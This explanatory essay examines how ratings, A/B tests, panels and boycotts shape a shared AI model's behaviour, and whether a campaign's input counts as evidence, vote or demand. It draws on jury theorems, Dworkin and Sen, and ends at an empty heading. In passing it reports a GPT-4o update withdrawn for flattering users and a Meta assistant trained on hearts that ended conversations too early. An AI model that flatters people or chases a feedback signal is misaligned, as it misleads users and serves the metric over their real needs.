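# Legitimate user input and manipulation in shaping the values of a shared AI system

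## How many users' reactions become one model's behaviour

A large language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that writes answers to what people type. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each offer a handful of these models to a very large number of people. OpenAI's assistant ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, by the company's count, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026). Because these users share a model, a change the company makes for some of them also reaches the others. In late October 2026, OpenAI updated the model behind the free version of ChatGPT so that it flattered less and wrote answers about 12% shorter. Everyone on the free plan got the new style, whether or not they had disliked the old one, and the updated model had a higher rate of factual errors on all six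 of OpenAI's measures.

Users' ratings, choices, survey answers and protests help a company decide how its model should behave, and there is a good case for listening to them. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that the paid experts who usually judge a model's answers work from guidelines, and that their priorities can differ from those of ordinary users. But if the public can correct a model, an organised group can use the same means to change its behaviour for everybody. Someone at the company then has to judge whether a given wave of input should change the model.

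### The routes from users to the model

A feedback signal is any user reaction that a developer uses to adjust a model. Examples include tapping the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under an answer, choosing between two answers side by side, and patterns of use such as whether a person comes back the next day. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, when a user rates an answer, the company may train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out of training. According to *Is my data used for model training?*, Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, stores the conversation for up to five years and removes its link to the user's identity before using the feedback. This protects privacy, but it probably also means that any check for one person rating a hundred times has to happen before the link is removed.

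Users' reactions also affect which version of a model the company releases. In an A/B test, a company gives a new version to a random group of users, keeps the others on the old one and compares how the two groups react. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes small A/B tests before a launch, in which the company looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and usage. Participants may not know that a tap will count towards a launch decision. Sometimes the company openly asks for feedback. Before a merger of ChatGPT's chat and work modes planned for December 2026, it gave the merged version to a small group of paying users and invited comments. TechRadar's *‘Every bit of personality I worked hard to craft is completely gone’* takes its title from one of those comments.

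A slower route uses a recruited panel and a written document. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), it recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries to test the document against their own views. Each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking. Participants also rated criteria for a good answer from -10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this) and could add their own, according to OpenAI's alignment blog. The researchers then had an AI model rank the same answers by the Spec. The model's rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time, and the disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience. OpenAI adopted some of the resulting proposals, deferred others and set others aside. It did not ask the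 participants whether the final wording matched what they had meant.

Users can also bypass these channels and pressure the company publicly. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 and removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT, users complained, and OpenAI restored the old model within a week, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025). Only paying subscribers got it back, and OpenAI retired it in February 2026. By then a petition had more than 20,000 signatures and some users had written to investors such as Microsoft and SoftBank, according to National Herald's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users*. OpenAI said that only about 0.1% of its users still chose GPT-4o, according to Mint's *OpenAI accused of ‘betrayal’, sent ChatGPT cancellation warnings after GPT-4o shutdown*. Out of 500 million users, 0.1% would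 be half a million people, so the group could accurately be described as either a tiny share of users or a very large number of people.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of the protest movement, traces the protest partly to people's reliance on the model for work and partly to their emotional attachment to it. It also finds that losing the choice of model turned private grievances into arguments about fair procedure. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) finds that petitions and other collective action account for about 11% of the discussion it examined, and users' rights and AI governance for about 10%.

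In another case, OpenAI made its model's tone less soothing for every user in March 2026, after people complained on Reddit that it treated them as if they were panicking and some cancelled their subscriptions. Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT’s New Update Will ‘Reduce the Cringe’ Factor* reproduces the company's post, which said, "We heard your feedback loud and clear."

### Training from human feedback

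Ratings alter a model's answers through training. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, set out the standard procedure, which engineers call reinforcement learning from human feedback. It begins with judgements. People see a prompt and two answers, and pick the better answer. The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those picks. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, a score r. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, ties the scores of two answers A and B to the share of people who prefer A:

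P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If 70% of the judges prefer A, the best-fitting scores differ by about 0.85, because ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. The reward model can also score answers that nobody has rated, which is how a limited set of judgements affects every conversation.

In the final step, the original model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the developer adjusts the original model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps it from drifting too far from where it started. In the idealised mathematics of Halpern and colleagues, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr) and rescales, where r is the answer's score and β is the strength of the adjustment. Suppose the original model gave A and B equally often, and 70% of judges preferred A. With β = 1, the trained model gives A and B in a 70:30 ratio. With β = 5, the ratio is about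 69 to 1, so the model rarely gives the answer that three in ten judges preferred. Turning judgements into scores also involves an aggregation rule, a procedure that combines many judgements into one result. Under ideal conditions, this rule ranks answers as the Borda count, an old voting method, would.

Companies rarely train a model on a single score. OpenAI says it wants to reward answers that are correct, helpful, safe, consistent with its Model Spec, and liked by users. The developer decides how much each of these counts and can get the balance wrong, as OpenAI found in April 2025 when it withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered people. The update's training had included a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

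Han and colleagues at Meta traced the whole process by which users' reactions change a model. They used the hearts that users of Meta's assistant can attach to messages, partly because people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to still be using the assistant in the second week. Only about 0.1% of messages received a heart. The researchers built a set of a million examples, raised the share with hearts to 10%, and trained a reward model to predict which answers would receive one. Across ten versions of the assistant, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the changes in hearts that users gave.

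They then trained three versions of the assistant with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, varying only the weight on hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

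The results in the last column arose because people often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so training for hearts produced an assistant that said goodbye too early, in some cases on every turn. The reward model also gave proper refusals lower scores, since few people send a heart after a refusal, and the researchers relied on the safety score to offset this. The 28% gain was small in absolute terms, at about 128 hearts per 100,000 messages instead of 100. Hearts also clustered in emotional companionship, recommendations and personal writing, so they did not represent the full range of users' needs. If Meta had released the third version to everyone, people who had never used the button would have received the same gushing assistant.

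### The shared default and the personal setting

Giving every user a different model would remove some of these conflicts, and users can customise the shared model to a degree. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates hard rules, which no user or business can switch off, from defaults, which apply unless a user or business changes them. Users can shift some defaults, such as tone, without an explicit request, but only an explicit instruction can override others, such as truthfulness. ChatGPT also lets people save custom instructions that apply to their own conversations.

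A lot of feedback belongs in those personal settings. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, collected corrections and complaints that people typed during real conversations in English. One person asked for a pasta recipe and later said that it should be vegan, which is no reason to give everyone vegan recipes. The researchers had an AI model decide which complaints ought to change the answer for all future users with the same question, and it selected 47.9%. A human checker agreed with 86.1% of a sample of 165 decisions. The share would surely differ for other kinds of conversation, and the researchers were looking for useful corrections, so the result offers little guidance on disputes over values. A thumbs-down without a comment gives the developer much less to sort by than these written complaints.

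Personal settings do not determine what the model should tell people who have expressed no preference. Many people never change a setting, and someone new to a subject may not know there is anything to change.

### What the buttons invite people to say

*Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) reports a survey of 526 ChatGPT users from May 2023. 76.0% had used the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons and 62.9% had rated a regenerated answer, but only 29.0% had written a comment. Those who wrote comments mostly wanted to improve the product. Expressing a social or ethical concern ranked last among the motives the researchers listed. Only 11.2% of the commenters recalled any follow-up from OpenAI.

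Cooper and Zafiroglu blame the design of the interface, which took ratings from one person at a time, gave users no way to discuss an answer with each other and did not let them revise a rating later. They conclude that it encouraged quick verdicts on performance and discouraged groups from giving feedback as groups. Their description of the interface is convincing, but the survey cannot show that the design caused the silence on ethics, because no respondent used a different one and people may have cared more about wrong answers. The sample was also young and mostly male, and the researchers say it does not represent any wider group. Still, the interface gives a group no way to object to an answer collectively, though the group can ask its members to rate the answer individually.

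### The question, and an invented case

Suppose a company receives 6,000 thumbs-down ratings in three days. The company can't tell from the total alone whether the public is reporting that its model has something wrong or one group is trying to control the answer everyone else will receive.

An organised campaign is any group of people acting together to change the model, whether openly or covertly, honestly or dishonestly, so calling something a campaign doesn't imply that it is right or wrong. Brigading is a narrower term for a group from outside the usual raters mobilising to swing a result that the developer treats as the view of all users. Its members may be real people with sincere opinions. Capture is lasting control of the model's values by a subset of the people it serves, by its owner or by a state, while the company presents the model as serving everyone. A developer override is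 the developer's decision to reject, limit or reverse the effect of user input. An override can stop brigading, but a company that overrides its users whenever it dislikes their answer has moved some way towards capture by its owner.

The following case and its figures are invented. A cochlear implant is a surgically placed device that gives some deaf people a sense of sound. Many Deaf people (the capital letter marks a community with its own sign languages) object to implanting it in young children. When a user asks about implants for a deaf child, a shared assistant describes the benefits and these objections without recommending for or against the implant. A campaign wants it to recommend implants by default.

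| Part of the invented case | Figures |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ratings of these answers | 300 accounts a day, one rating each, 70% thumbs-up |
| Extra ratings in three days | 6,000 thumbs-down from 4,200 accounts |
| Share from accounts created that week | 2,600 ratings from 1,200 accounts |
| Share from established accounts | 3,400 ratings from 3,000 accounts, after a parents' forum publicly asked its members to rate |
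| Random panel of 1,000 users | 62% for the change, 38% against |
| Deaf members of that panel | 40 people, 30 of them against |

If ordinary raters continue at their usual rate, they give 900 ratings over the three days, 630 of them thumbs-up. The campaign's 6,000 thumbs-down lower the answer's approval from 70% to about 9%, although no ordinary rater has changed their mind. A reward model trained on those ratings would score the balanced answer much lower. The ratings wouldn't show why people disliked the answer, since a thumbs-down from a parent who wants a recommendation looks the same as one from a reader who found the answer too long.

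Under either default, a parent can ask the assistant for the case for implants. The dispute is over what the assistant tells a parent who has just learned that their child is deaf and asks only what the options are.

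## Deciding whether the input is evidence, a vote or a demand

The company in the invented case can treat its 6,000 thumbs-down ratings as evidence that the answer about implants is wrong or unhelpful, as votes on the default, or as a demand from people who may leave if it refuses. Each use can go wrong in a different way. If 3,000 parents read the same forum post and then rate alike, their ratings are poor evidence on a medical fact, because they may all repeat one opinion. But a vote open to those parents should still count all 3,000. So the company can't tell whether a campaign has manipulated the result until it knows what it is using the ratings for.

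Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, draws a similar distinction for annotators, the people companies recruit to judge a model's answers. Annotators may extend the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time for, in which case the designers can overrule them freely. They may supply evidence, for instance on whether a medication dose is correct. Or they may have authority to settle a question, such as whether the model should take sides in a political controversy. Coyne does not include demands, probably because annotators are not customers who can threaten to leave.

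### Evidence and the jury theorem

Input is good evidence when people know something about the question, report what they really think and reach their views separately. The case for separate views comes from a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains, the theorem covers a majority decision between two options, one of which is correct. If every member has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and these chances are independent, the majority's chance of being right rises with the size of the group and approaches certainty.

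Suppose 101 people judge whether an answer is accurate, and each is right 55% of the time. The majority is right when at least 51 of them are:

P(majority right) = Σ (k = 51 to 101) C(101, k) × 0.55^k × 0.45^(101−k) ≈ 0.84

A normal approximation gives the same figure. On average, 55.55 of the 101 people are right, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread around the average) of √(101 × 0.55 × 0.45) ≈ 5. The majority is right when more than 50.5 people are right. That cutoff is about one standard deviation below the average, and about 84% of a normal curve lies above it. With 1,001 people, the majority would be right about 99.9% of the time.

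Now suppose 30 of the 101 copy one leader, who is also right 55% of the time. The leader and the copiers form a bloc of 31, and the other 70 judge for themselves.

- If the leader is right, the bloc supplies 31 correct judgements and the majority needs only 20 more from the other 70. This is almost certain, since about 38 or 39 of them are usually right.
- If the leader is wrong, the majority needs 51 correct judgements from those 70, which happens about 0.2% of the time.

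The majority's chance of being right is now 0.55 × 1 + 0.45 × 0.002 ≈ 0.55, no better than the leader's alone, even though the independent judges outnumber the bloc by more than two to one. With only ten copiers, it would be about 73%.

Copying doesn't always do harm. The philosopher Estlund argues in *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* that having opinion leaders does not by itself settle whether judgements are independent, and that deferring to them can help under some conditions. In the example, if the leader were a specialist who was right 90% of the time, the majority would be right about 90% of the time, compared with 84% without copying. A patients' forum that follows a good doctor may therefore give better evidence than its members would separately. But a developer who sees only ratings doesn't know whether there is a leader or how good the leader is, and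 so should not treat 31 matching ratings as 31 separate findings.

People who never talk to one another can also make the same mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that secret ballots do not make judgements independent, because voters may share misleading evidence. Under a revised theorem it describes, even a very large group is only as reliable as its evidence. If the evidence points the right way on 80% of questions and misleads people on the other 20%, the majority will be right about 80% of the time, however many people join. Where a misconception is common, adding people makes the majority less reliable. If each of 101 independent judges is right only 45% of the time, their majority is right about 16% of the time.

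### The same bloc in a vote

Suppose instead that the 101 people are choosing whether answers should open with a short summary, a question with no correct answer to discover. The 31 members of the bloc belong to a club, talk it over and all decide that they want the summary. The other 70 split 40 to 30 against it. The bloc turns a narrow defeat into a 61 to 40 win, and nobody has grounds to complain, because 61 people do want the summary. A statistician estimating a drug dose could reasonably count the bloc as close to one opinion, but doing so here would give 31 people about the say of one person.

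Persuading friends, forming a group and voting together are ordinary politics. Unequal weight would spoil the vote, for example if some members voted twice or if the organisers told only one side that a vote was taking place. Expertise also matters less when the input is a vote. A doctor's opinion should count for more than a layperson's on a drug dose, but not on whether a summary is pleasant to read.

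A company may use an opinion poll only as evidence of what people want, even if the poll looks like a vote. OpenAI did roughly this in its collective alignment project, deciding for itself which of the resulting proposals to adopt. In Coyne's view, a group of annotators has authority only if it represents the population and the company has agreed, at least implicitly, to be bound by it. Users who happen to tap a thumbs-down button meet neither condition.

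The usual training method obscures the difference. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, note that it assumes a single true reward that people's judgements reflect, apart from noise. It therefore treats every judgement as evidence. If 62% of people prefer one answer and 38% the other, the reward model gives the answers scores about 0.49 apart, whether the 38% misread a fact or understood everything and wanted something else.

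### Fair procedures and good results

Here, a decision is legitimate when even people who dislike it have good reason to accept it. Philosophers of democracy disagree about where that reason comes from. On a procedural view, it comes from how the group decided, for instance by giving everyone an equal chance to influence the outcome. On an outcome-based view, it comes from how good the decisions tend to be. Dietrich and Spiekermann's *Jury Theorems* explains that arguments from the wisdom of crowds belong to the outcome-based view because they assume that one option really is better.

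Relying on results may favour letting fewer people decide. Condorcet's theorem assumes that everyone is equally competent. Without that assumption, adding less competent members can make a majority less reliable, and a small group of experts may do better than the public. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Estlund accepts that some people are more competent than others but still rejects rule by the competent. He argues that nobody can identify the competent beyond reasonable doubt, so those left out could rightly object to being ruled by them. This objection is especially strong against an AI company, which would choose the experts itself and might choose people who agreed with it.

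On a purely procedural view, it is hard to explain why anyone should vote at all. Tossing a coin also treats everyone equally, yet few people would accept it as a way to set a medicine's dose. A defender can reply that fairness requires equal influence, and a coin toss gives nobody any influence. This meets the coin toss objection, but it doesn't help when people with equal influence choose a dose that harms the patient. Voting also looks less fair to people who lose every time. Coyne notes that majority rule has a stronger claim on the losers when a series of votes on different issues gives them other chances to win.

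The two views can be combined. Coyne cites Estlund's comparison with juries: people have reason to accept a verdict both because jurors are chosen at random and because juries tend to get at the truth. For a shared model, the weight given to each reason should depend on whether anyone can check the result. Clinical trials and medical records can show that a dose is wrong, however fair the vote for it was. But evidence of this kind can't settle whether the default answer ought to be warm or formal, so a company that wants users to accept its choice has to rely mainly on how it made the choice.

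### The QuitGPT boycott as a demand

People who make a demand tell a company what they want and what they will do if it refuses. QuitGPT, a boycott of ChatGPT that began in late January 2026, is an example. Its organisers were dozens of left-leaning activists in their teens and twenties, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI users are cancelling their subscriptions after a co-founder's shocking donation*. They objected that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a political fund that supports President Trump.

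The boycott grew after OpenAI made a deal with the US Department of Defense. Anthropic had asked the department to guarantee that it would not use the company's technology for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The government refused, and OpenAI announced its deal within hours, as KTVU's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026) reports.

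The organisers gave their demands to Psst.org, a nonprofit that helps technology workers disclose wrongdoing, in the interview *Raving Against the Machine*. They wanted OpenAI's executives to stop donating to Trump and to the technology industry's political funds, and they wanted the company to refuse to let anyone use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. They said they would keep up the boycott until they could verify that OpenAI had met these demands. None of the demands concerns how ChatGPT answers questions. If supporters had protested by giving a thumbs-down to good recipes and spreadsheet formulas, they would have told OpenAI nothing about donations, and any reward model trained on those ratings would have learned to give good answers lower scores.

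Nobody outside the campaign appears to have verified its figures. In February the organisers claimed more than 17,000 registrations on their website and 700,000 expressions of sympathy, according to SRF's *Boykott gegen ChatGPT*. On 2 March, *'Cancel ChatGPT'* (Farrant, 2026) reported the campaign's claim that more than 1.5 million people had "taken action", and within days the campaign was claiming 2.5 million. That total included people who had cancelled a subscription, promised to stop using the app or only shared news of the boycott. A reader commenting on *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting Chat GPT* noticed that the website let visitors tick several boxes, only one of which said they had cancelled.

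The organisers later told Psst.org that 4.5 million people had joined and estimated that the campaign had directly caused more than 200,000 cancellations. Psst.org said it had not verified these figures, yet its introduction describes more than four million people cancelling subscriptions. If both of the organisers' figures were right, fewer than one in twenty participants would have cancelled because of the campaign. The Business Standard's *Over 2.5m users boycott ChatGPT after OpenAI-Pentagon deal* provides some evidence of a reaction from outside the campaign, citing the analytics firm Sensor Tower and TechCrunch for a 295% one-day rise in US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app. But a percentage rise doesn't show how many people left or how many of them came back.

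OpenAI can count its own cancellations, so it doesn't need the organisers' total to judge the threat. It also has commercial reasons to weigh people unequally, which is normal in bargaining but would be a serious fault in a vote. OpenAI loses $20 a month when a subscriber leaves, while the commenter on the boycott article wondered whether quitting the free version might even help the company by saving computing costs.

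It is hard to tell whether the boycott worked, because employees and journalists were pressing OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, at the same time. After the backlash, Altman said the department had confirmed that agencies such as the NSA would not get access to OpenAI's services without changes to the contract, according to SlashGear's *Cries To 'Cancel ChatGPT' Grow Over Recent Department Of Defense Deal*. The organisers also say that he admitted to staff that he had handled the deal badly. They have since turned to elections. QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future* asks politicians to refuse money from Leading the Future, a political fund that the site links to Brockman.

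Customers are entitled to stop paying a company whose conduct they dislike, and the company is entitled to give in. They can also make demands about the model's behaviour, as the subscribers who wanted GPT-4o back did. A company that gives in should record the change as a concession and say so. If it feeds the protesters' ratings into training instead, their complaint will affect the reward model's scores for other questions and users, without anyone having decided that it should. The concession may also be hard to undo later, because it will be one of many influences on those scores.

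### When a thumbs-down could be any of the three

A person may have several reasons for one action. Alfred Stephen, a software developer in Singapore, was already frustrated with ChatGPT's coding and rambling replies when he learned of Brockman's donation, according to Attack of the Fanboy. He cancelled, and when a survey asked what OpenAI could have done to keep him, he wrote, "Don't support the fascist regime." His cancellation was partly evidence about the product and partly a political demand. The survey answer recorded only the demand, and a thumbs-down would have recorded neither reason.

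Vague questions cause the same trouble among annotators. In 2022 OpenAI told its annotators to make answers "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne argues that this left them unsure whether to apply company policy, their own views or the standards of their community, and suggests that such instructions may partly explain why annotators so often disagree. The obvious remedy is to ask separate questions. An answer to "Given what you know, is this true?" is evidence, while an answer to "Should the system be able to give this answer?" is closer to a vote. Coyne recommends also separating the kinds of judgement in training, but admits that this takes more computing and doesn't settle how much each kind should count. People can also answer separate questions strategically, for example by calling an answer false when they simply dislike it, if factual complaints get faster results.

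A written comment can be strong evidence even when it comes from one person. Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted errors in answers to difficult questions and asked AI models to repair them, with or without simulated user feedback. The stronger model fixed 95.6% of the errors with feedback and 86.3% without it, while the smaller model fixed 77.9% and 42.7%. But when the stronger model had fixed an error only with feedback, an AI judge preferred the corrected answer just 54.6% of the time. A company that lets an AI model decide which complaints have merit may therefore discard strong evidence.

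The company should treat a thumbs-down without a comment as weak evidence that something is wrong with the answer. It isn't a vote, because nobody announced one, and it can't be a demand when the user hasn't said what they want. If such ratings suddenly rise, the company has good reason to reread the answer and ask users what they meant.

This approach gives the company wide discretion. It could call ratings a vote when it liked the result and poor evidence when it didn't. Coyne warns of a related abuse, in which a company claims to defer to experts or the public while keeping control, and so appears to shift responsibility for harm that is still largely its own. The best protection is for the company to state how it will use the input before seeing any. Some conduct is wrong however the input is used. Fake accounts, for example, make evidence seem to come from more people than it does, add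 votes that belong to nobody and exaggerate how many customers might leave.

### Facts and recommendations in the invented case

The dispute over cochlear implants involves questions of both fact and value. How often the surgery causes complications and how much speech children gain are matters of evidence. On these, one surgeon who points to an error and supplies a study should outweigh all 6,000 ratings. Deaf adults who grew up with or without implants also have evidence that surgeons lack, for example about schooling and daily life. If the answer left out that a child's age affects the benefit, and a parent said so in a comment, the company should check the claim and, if it is right, correct the answer, even if that parent belonged to the campaign.

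Whether the assistant should go on to recommend implants depends on how to weigh access to spoken language against a childhood in a signing community, and on who should do the weighing. The company has better reason to treat this as a choice of values and put it to a vote than to treat the ratings as evidence of a correct answer. The question could still have a correct answer, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows for moral facts of this kind, as long as they don't depend on how the group votes. But the hearing parents and Deaf users disagree about what would make a recommendation correct. The company therefore can't apply Condorcet's theorem to the ratings, because it has no agreed test for whether its raters are right more than half the time.

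The vote should not extend to facts. Coyne accepts that there is a fact about who won the 2020 US presidential election, but would let a representative group decide whether a model should state it or decline to answer. This seems to give the group too much power, since a majority could keep a true answer from everyone else. In the implant case, users could reasonably vote on whether the assistant makes a recommendation, but not on whether it mentions the risks of surgery.

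As evidence, the 3,400 ratings from established accounts may add little to the forum post that prompted them. As votes, they would count for at most 3,000, one per account, and the campaign's opponents never learned there was anything to vote on. The forum is also free to make a demand by announcing that its members will cancel unless the default changes, and the company can answer that openly as a business decision. The panel's 62% to 38% result is closer to a vote, but only 40 of its 1,000 members are deaf.

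## Deciding who has a say, and on which questions

Whether 40 deaf people on a panel of 1,000 are enough depends on who should have a say in the assistant's default answer about implants. If it is the assistant's users, a random sample of them that happens to include 40 deaf people may be enough. If it is the people who will live with the consequences, deaf people should make up far more than 4% of the panel. The company therefore has to settle standing, which is a person's claim to have a say on a given question about the model's behaviour, before it interprets the 62%.

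### Users, customers, the affected and the public

The people who use the model are the obvious candidates. They know when an answer has failed them, and if they dislike a default, they can only change a setting or leave. But most users have no stake in most disputes. Someone who uses the assistant only to fix spreadsheets should have a say in how it handles formulas, but very little say in how it talks to the parents of a deaf child.

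Paying users can also argue that they fund the service and often depend on it more heavily. This gives them a fair claim to a say in what they bought, such as how long an older model stays available. OpenAI's decision to restore GPT-4o only for subscribers fits that view. But it is a poor reason to give them more say over what the system tells everyone else, since a parent on the free plan needs a good answer about deafness as much as a subscriber does.

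Some people are affected by the model without ever using it. A tenant may receive an eviction letter that a landlord wrote with the assistant, and a deaf two-year-old is too young to type. Political theorists' all-affected principle holds that such people deserve a say. It works best when the group is small and easy to identify. *Online Communities as Collaborative Testbeds for Collective Alignment* (Zent, Khadar and colleagues, 2026) cites a project in which researchers and a food donation service designed a decision-support model with its stakeholders. The resulting system did better than the service's past allocations.

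A general assistant affects nearly everyone slightly, so the principle of giving a say to everyone affected needs a threshold, such as whether the answer bears on a person's health, livelihood or legal position. The decision can also change who is affected. If an assistant that used to refuse to write eviction letters starts writing them, tenants gain a stake they did not have before.

The general public has its strongest claim to a say where the model affects something people share, such as an election. Asking the public also stops the company from choosing a convenient group of "affected" people. Deciding which public to ask is hard, though, because a simple head count of the world, or of all users, would let a few large countries decide what people elsewhere hear about their own politics.

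Zent and colleagues would turn to online communities, which they define as spaces whose members share an identity and norms. ChatGPT's users as a whole don't form one. The researchers argue that members of such a community already debate hard trade-offs where they arise, and that their views develop over time, whereas a survey records isolated opinions at a single moment. The parents' forum in the invented case might well qualify, and so might a forum of Deaf signers. The company could learn from each forum what its own members think, but neither forum could represent the other. Zent and colleagues warn that a process loses legitimacy when its participants do not represent the wider group with a stake.

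Different groups have the best claim to a say on different questions. Subscribers have a good claim to a say on when a model they pay for is retired, users on the tone of everyday answers, patients and their families on medical defaults, and the public on how the system handles elections. A company that chooses one panel of stakeholders and uses it for every question will consult the wrong people on some of them.

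### Wishes about oneself and wishes about others

Someone entitled to a say may still want things that ought not to count. The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made the best-known argument for this in The New York Review of Books in February 1976, by comparing two rejected law school applicants. The University of Texas rejected Sweatt, a Black applicant, because state law reserved the school for whites. The University of Washington rejected DeFunis, a Jewish applicant whose grades and test scores would have been enough if he had belonged to certain other minorities. Dworkin wanted to defend Washington's policy and condemn Texas's. But Texas could claim that its policy satisfied more preferences overall, and Dworkin accepted that this was plausibly true in the 1940s.

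Dworkin's solution was to separate personal preferences, which are for one's own enjoyment of some good or opportunity, from external preferences, which are about the goods and opportunities other people get. In his example, a town can afford either a swimming pool or a theatre. Suppose 45 residents want to go to the theatre, 40 want to swim, and 15 would use neither but favour the pool because they think the theatre immoral. The pool wins by 55 to 45 if officials count every preference, but the theatre wins by 45 to 40 if they count only what people want for themselves. The result would be the same if the 15 had backed the pool because they admired athletes. Dworkin calls this double counting, because each swimmer benefits from their own preference and from somebody else's.

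The phrase "double counting" can be challenged because each of the 100 residents contributed exactly one preference. Dworkin's better argument is about equality. A person's chance of getting what they want should depend on how many others want something that competes with it, and how badly, rather than on whether the neighbours respect them.

Some utilitarians reply that in real life, hostile preferences will never outweigh the harm they do. Chang's *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (2000) recounts an exchange in which Bernard Williams imagined a majority so prejudiced that its discomfort at living near a small minority outweighed the suffering that removing the minority would cause. R. M. Hare answered that nobody's prejudice is that intense. Chang points out that it needn't be if there are enough prejudiced people per victim. Such ratios are ordinary on a shared model. If 500 million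 users would each slightly enjoy a default that mocks a group of 100,000, each member of the group would have to lose 5,000 times what each user gains for the total harm to equal the total enjoyment.

A user's wish that an assistant answer them bluntly is personal, while their wish that it answer everyone bluntly is mostly external. The company can't tell from a thumbs-down which kind of preference a user has. It might come from a mother who asked about implants for her son and wanted a recommendation, which is a personal preference, or from a forum member who asked only to vote against the answer other parents get, which is an external one. The company could separate the two by asking "How should the assistant answer you?" and "How should it answer other people who ask this?", and giving the second reply little or no weight in a count.

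This won't always work, because personal preferences can grow out of external ones. Dworkin's example is a white student who wants white classmates. The preference is about the student's own classmates, but it often rests on contempt for Black people, and Dworkin concedes that no practical test can always separate the two. Similarly, a user may ask an assistant never to include a same-sex couple in a maths problem. Granting the request in that user's own conversations affects few others, but counting it towards the default would let their opinion of gay people determine what gay users see.

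Michael Winger, a lawyer, raised a different objection in a letter to The New York Review of Books. He argued that the case for welfare programmes and charity must also depend on external preferences, so Dworkin's rule seems to exclude generosity along with prejudice. Dworkin's essay partly answers this by allowing what he calls ideal arguments, which don't depend on counting anyone's wishes. One example is the claim that a more equal society is better even if its citizens would rather have inequality. Similarly, a company can refuse to count a forum member's vote on other people's answers and still consider the reason behind it, for instance that doctors had told the family about implants too late. A weakness of this arrangement is that the company decides which reasons are good.

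### Sen's liberal paradox

Refusing to count people's wishes about others can rule out something everybody would prefer. The economist Amartya Sen proved a result of this kind in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970). He starts from a modest idea of liberty, under which society should let you have pink walls if you want them, even if most of the community would like your walls white. He then shows that this idea can conflict with the Pareto principle, which holds that if everyone prefers one state of affairs to another, the one they prefer is better.

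The usual illustration has two people, Lewd and Prude, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes. Futility Closet's *The Liberal Paradox* (2020) sets out their rankings, from best to worst:

- Lewd: Prude reads it, Lewd reads it, no one reads it.
- Prude: no one reads it, Prude reads it, Lewd reads it.

Lewd would enjoy reading the book, but would enjoy Prude's discomfort at reading it even more. Prude would dislike reading it, but would rather do so than let Lewd read it. Society has to rank the possible outcomes.

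1. Whether Lewd reads the book or no one does is Lewd's own affair. He would rather read it, so "Lewd reads" beats "no one reads".
2. Whether Prude reads it or no one does is Prude's own affair. He would rather not, so "no one reads" beats "Prude reads".
3. Both of them prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", so by the Pareto principle "Prude reads" beats "Lewd reads".

Put together, the three results go round in a circle, as Econlib also shows. Whatever society picks, some other outcome beats it.

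Sen concluded that the Pareto principle cannot hold as a universal rule. Chang would keep the principle and let people give up their rights by agreement. That fits the philosopher G. A. Cohen's account of the story, quoted in Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009), in which Lewd and Prude feel so strongly that they would agree that Prude alone reads the book. Two people might manage such a bargain, but hundreds of millions of users can't, and a company that assumed they had agreed would be overruling them. Mapping Ignorance reports a proof by the philosopher Hun Chung that the paradox can return even when people describe the same events differently.

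Dworkin's rule removes the cycle by counting only what each man wants for himself. Lewd wants to read the book and Prude doesn't, so "Lewd reads" satisfies both. Both would have preferred that Prude read it instead, but only because each cared so much about what the other read. The same reasoning applies to an assistant that can write explicit fiction. If each adult chooses whether to receive it, some users will be unhappy about what strangers are reading, but a company has good reason to accept that.

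### Answers that reach other people

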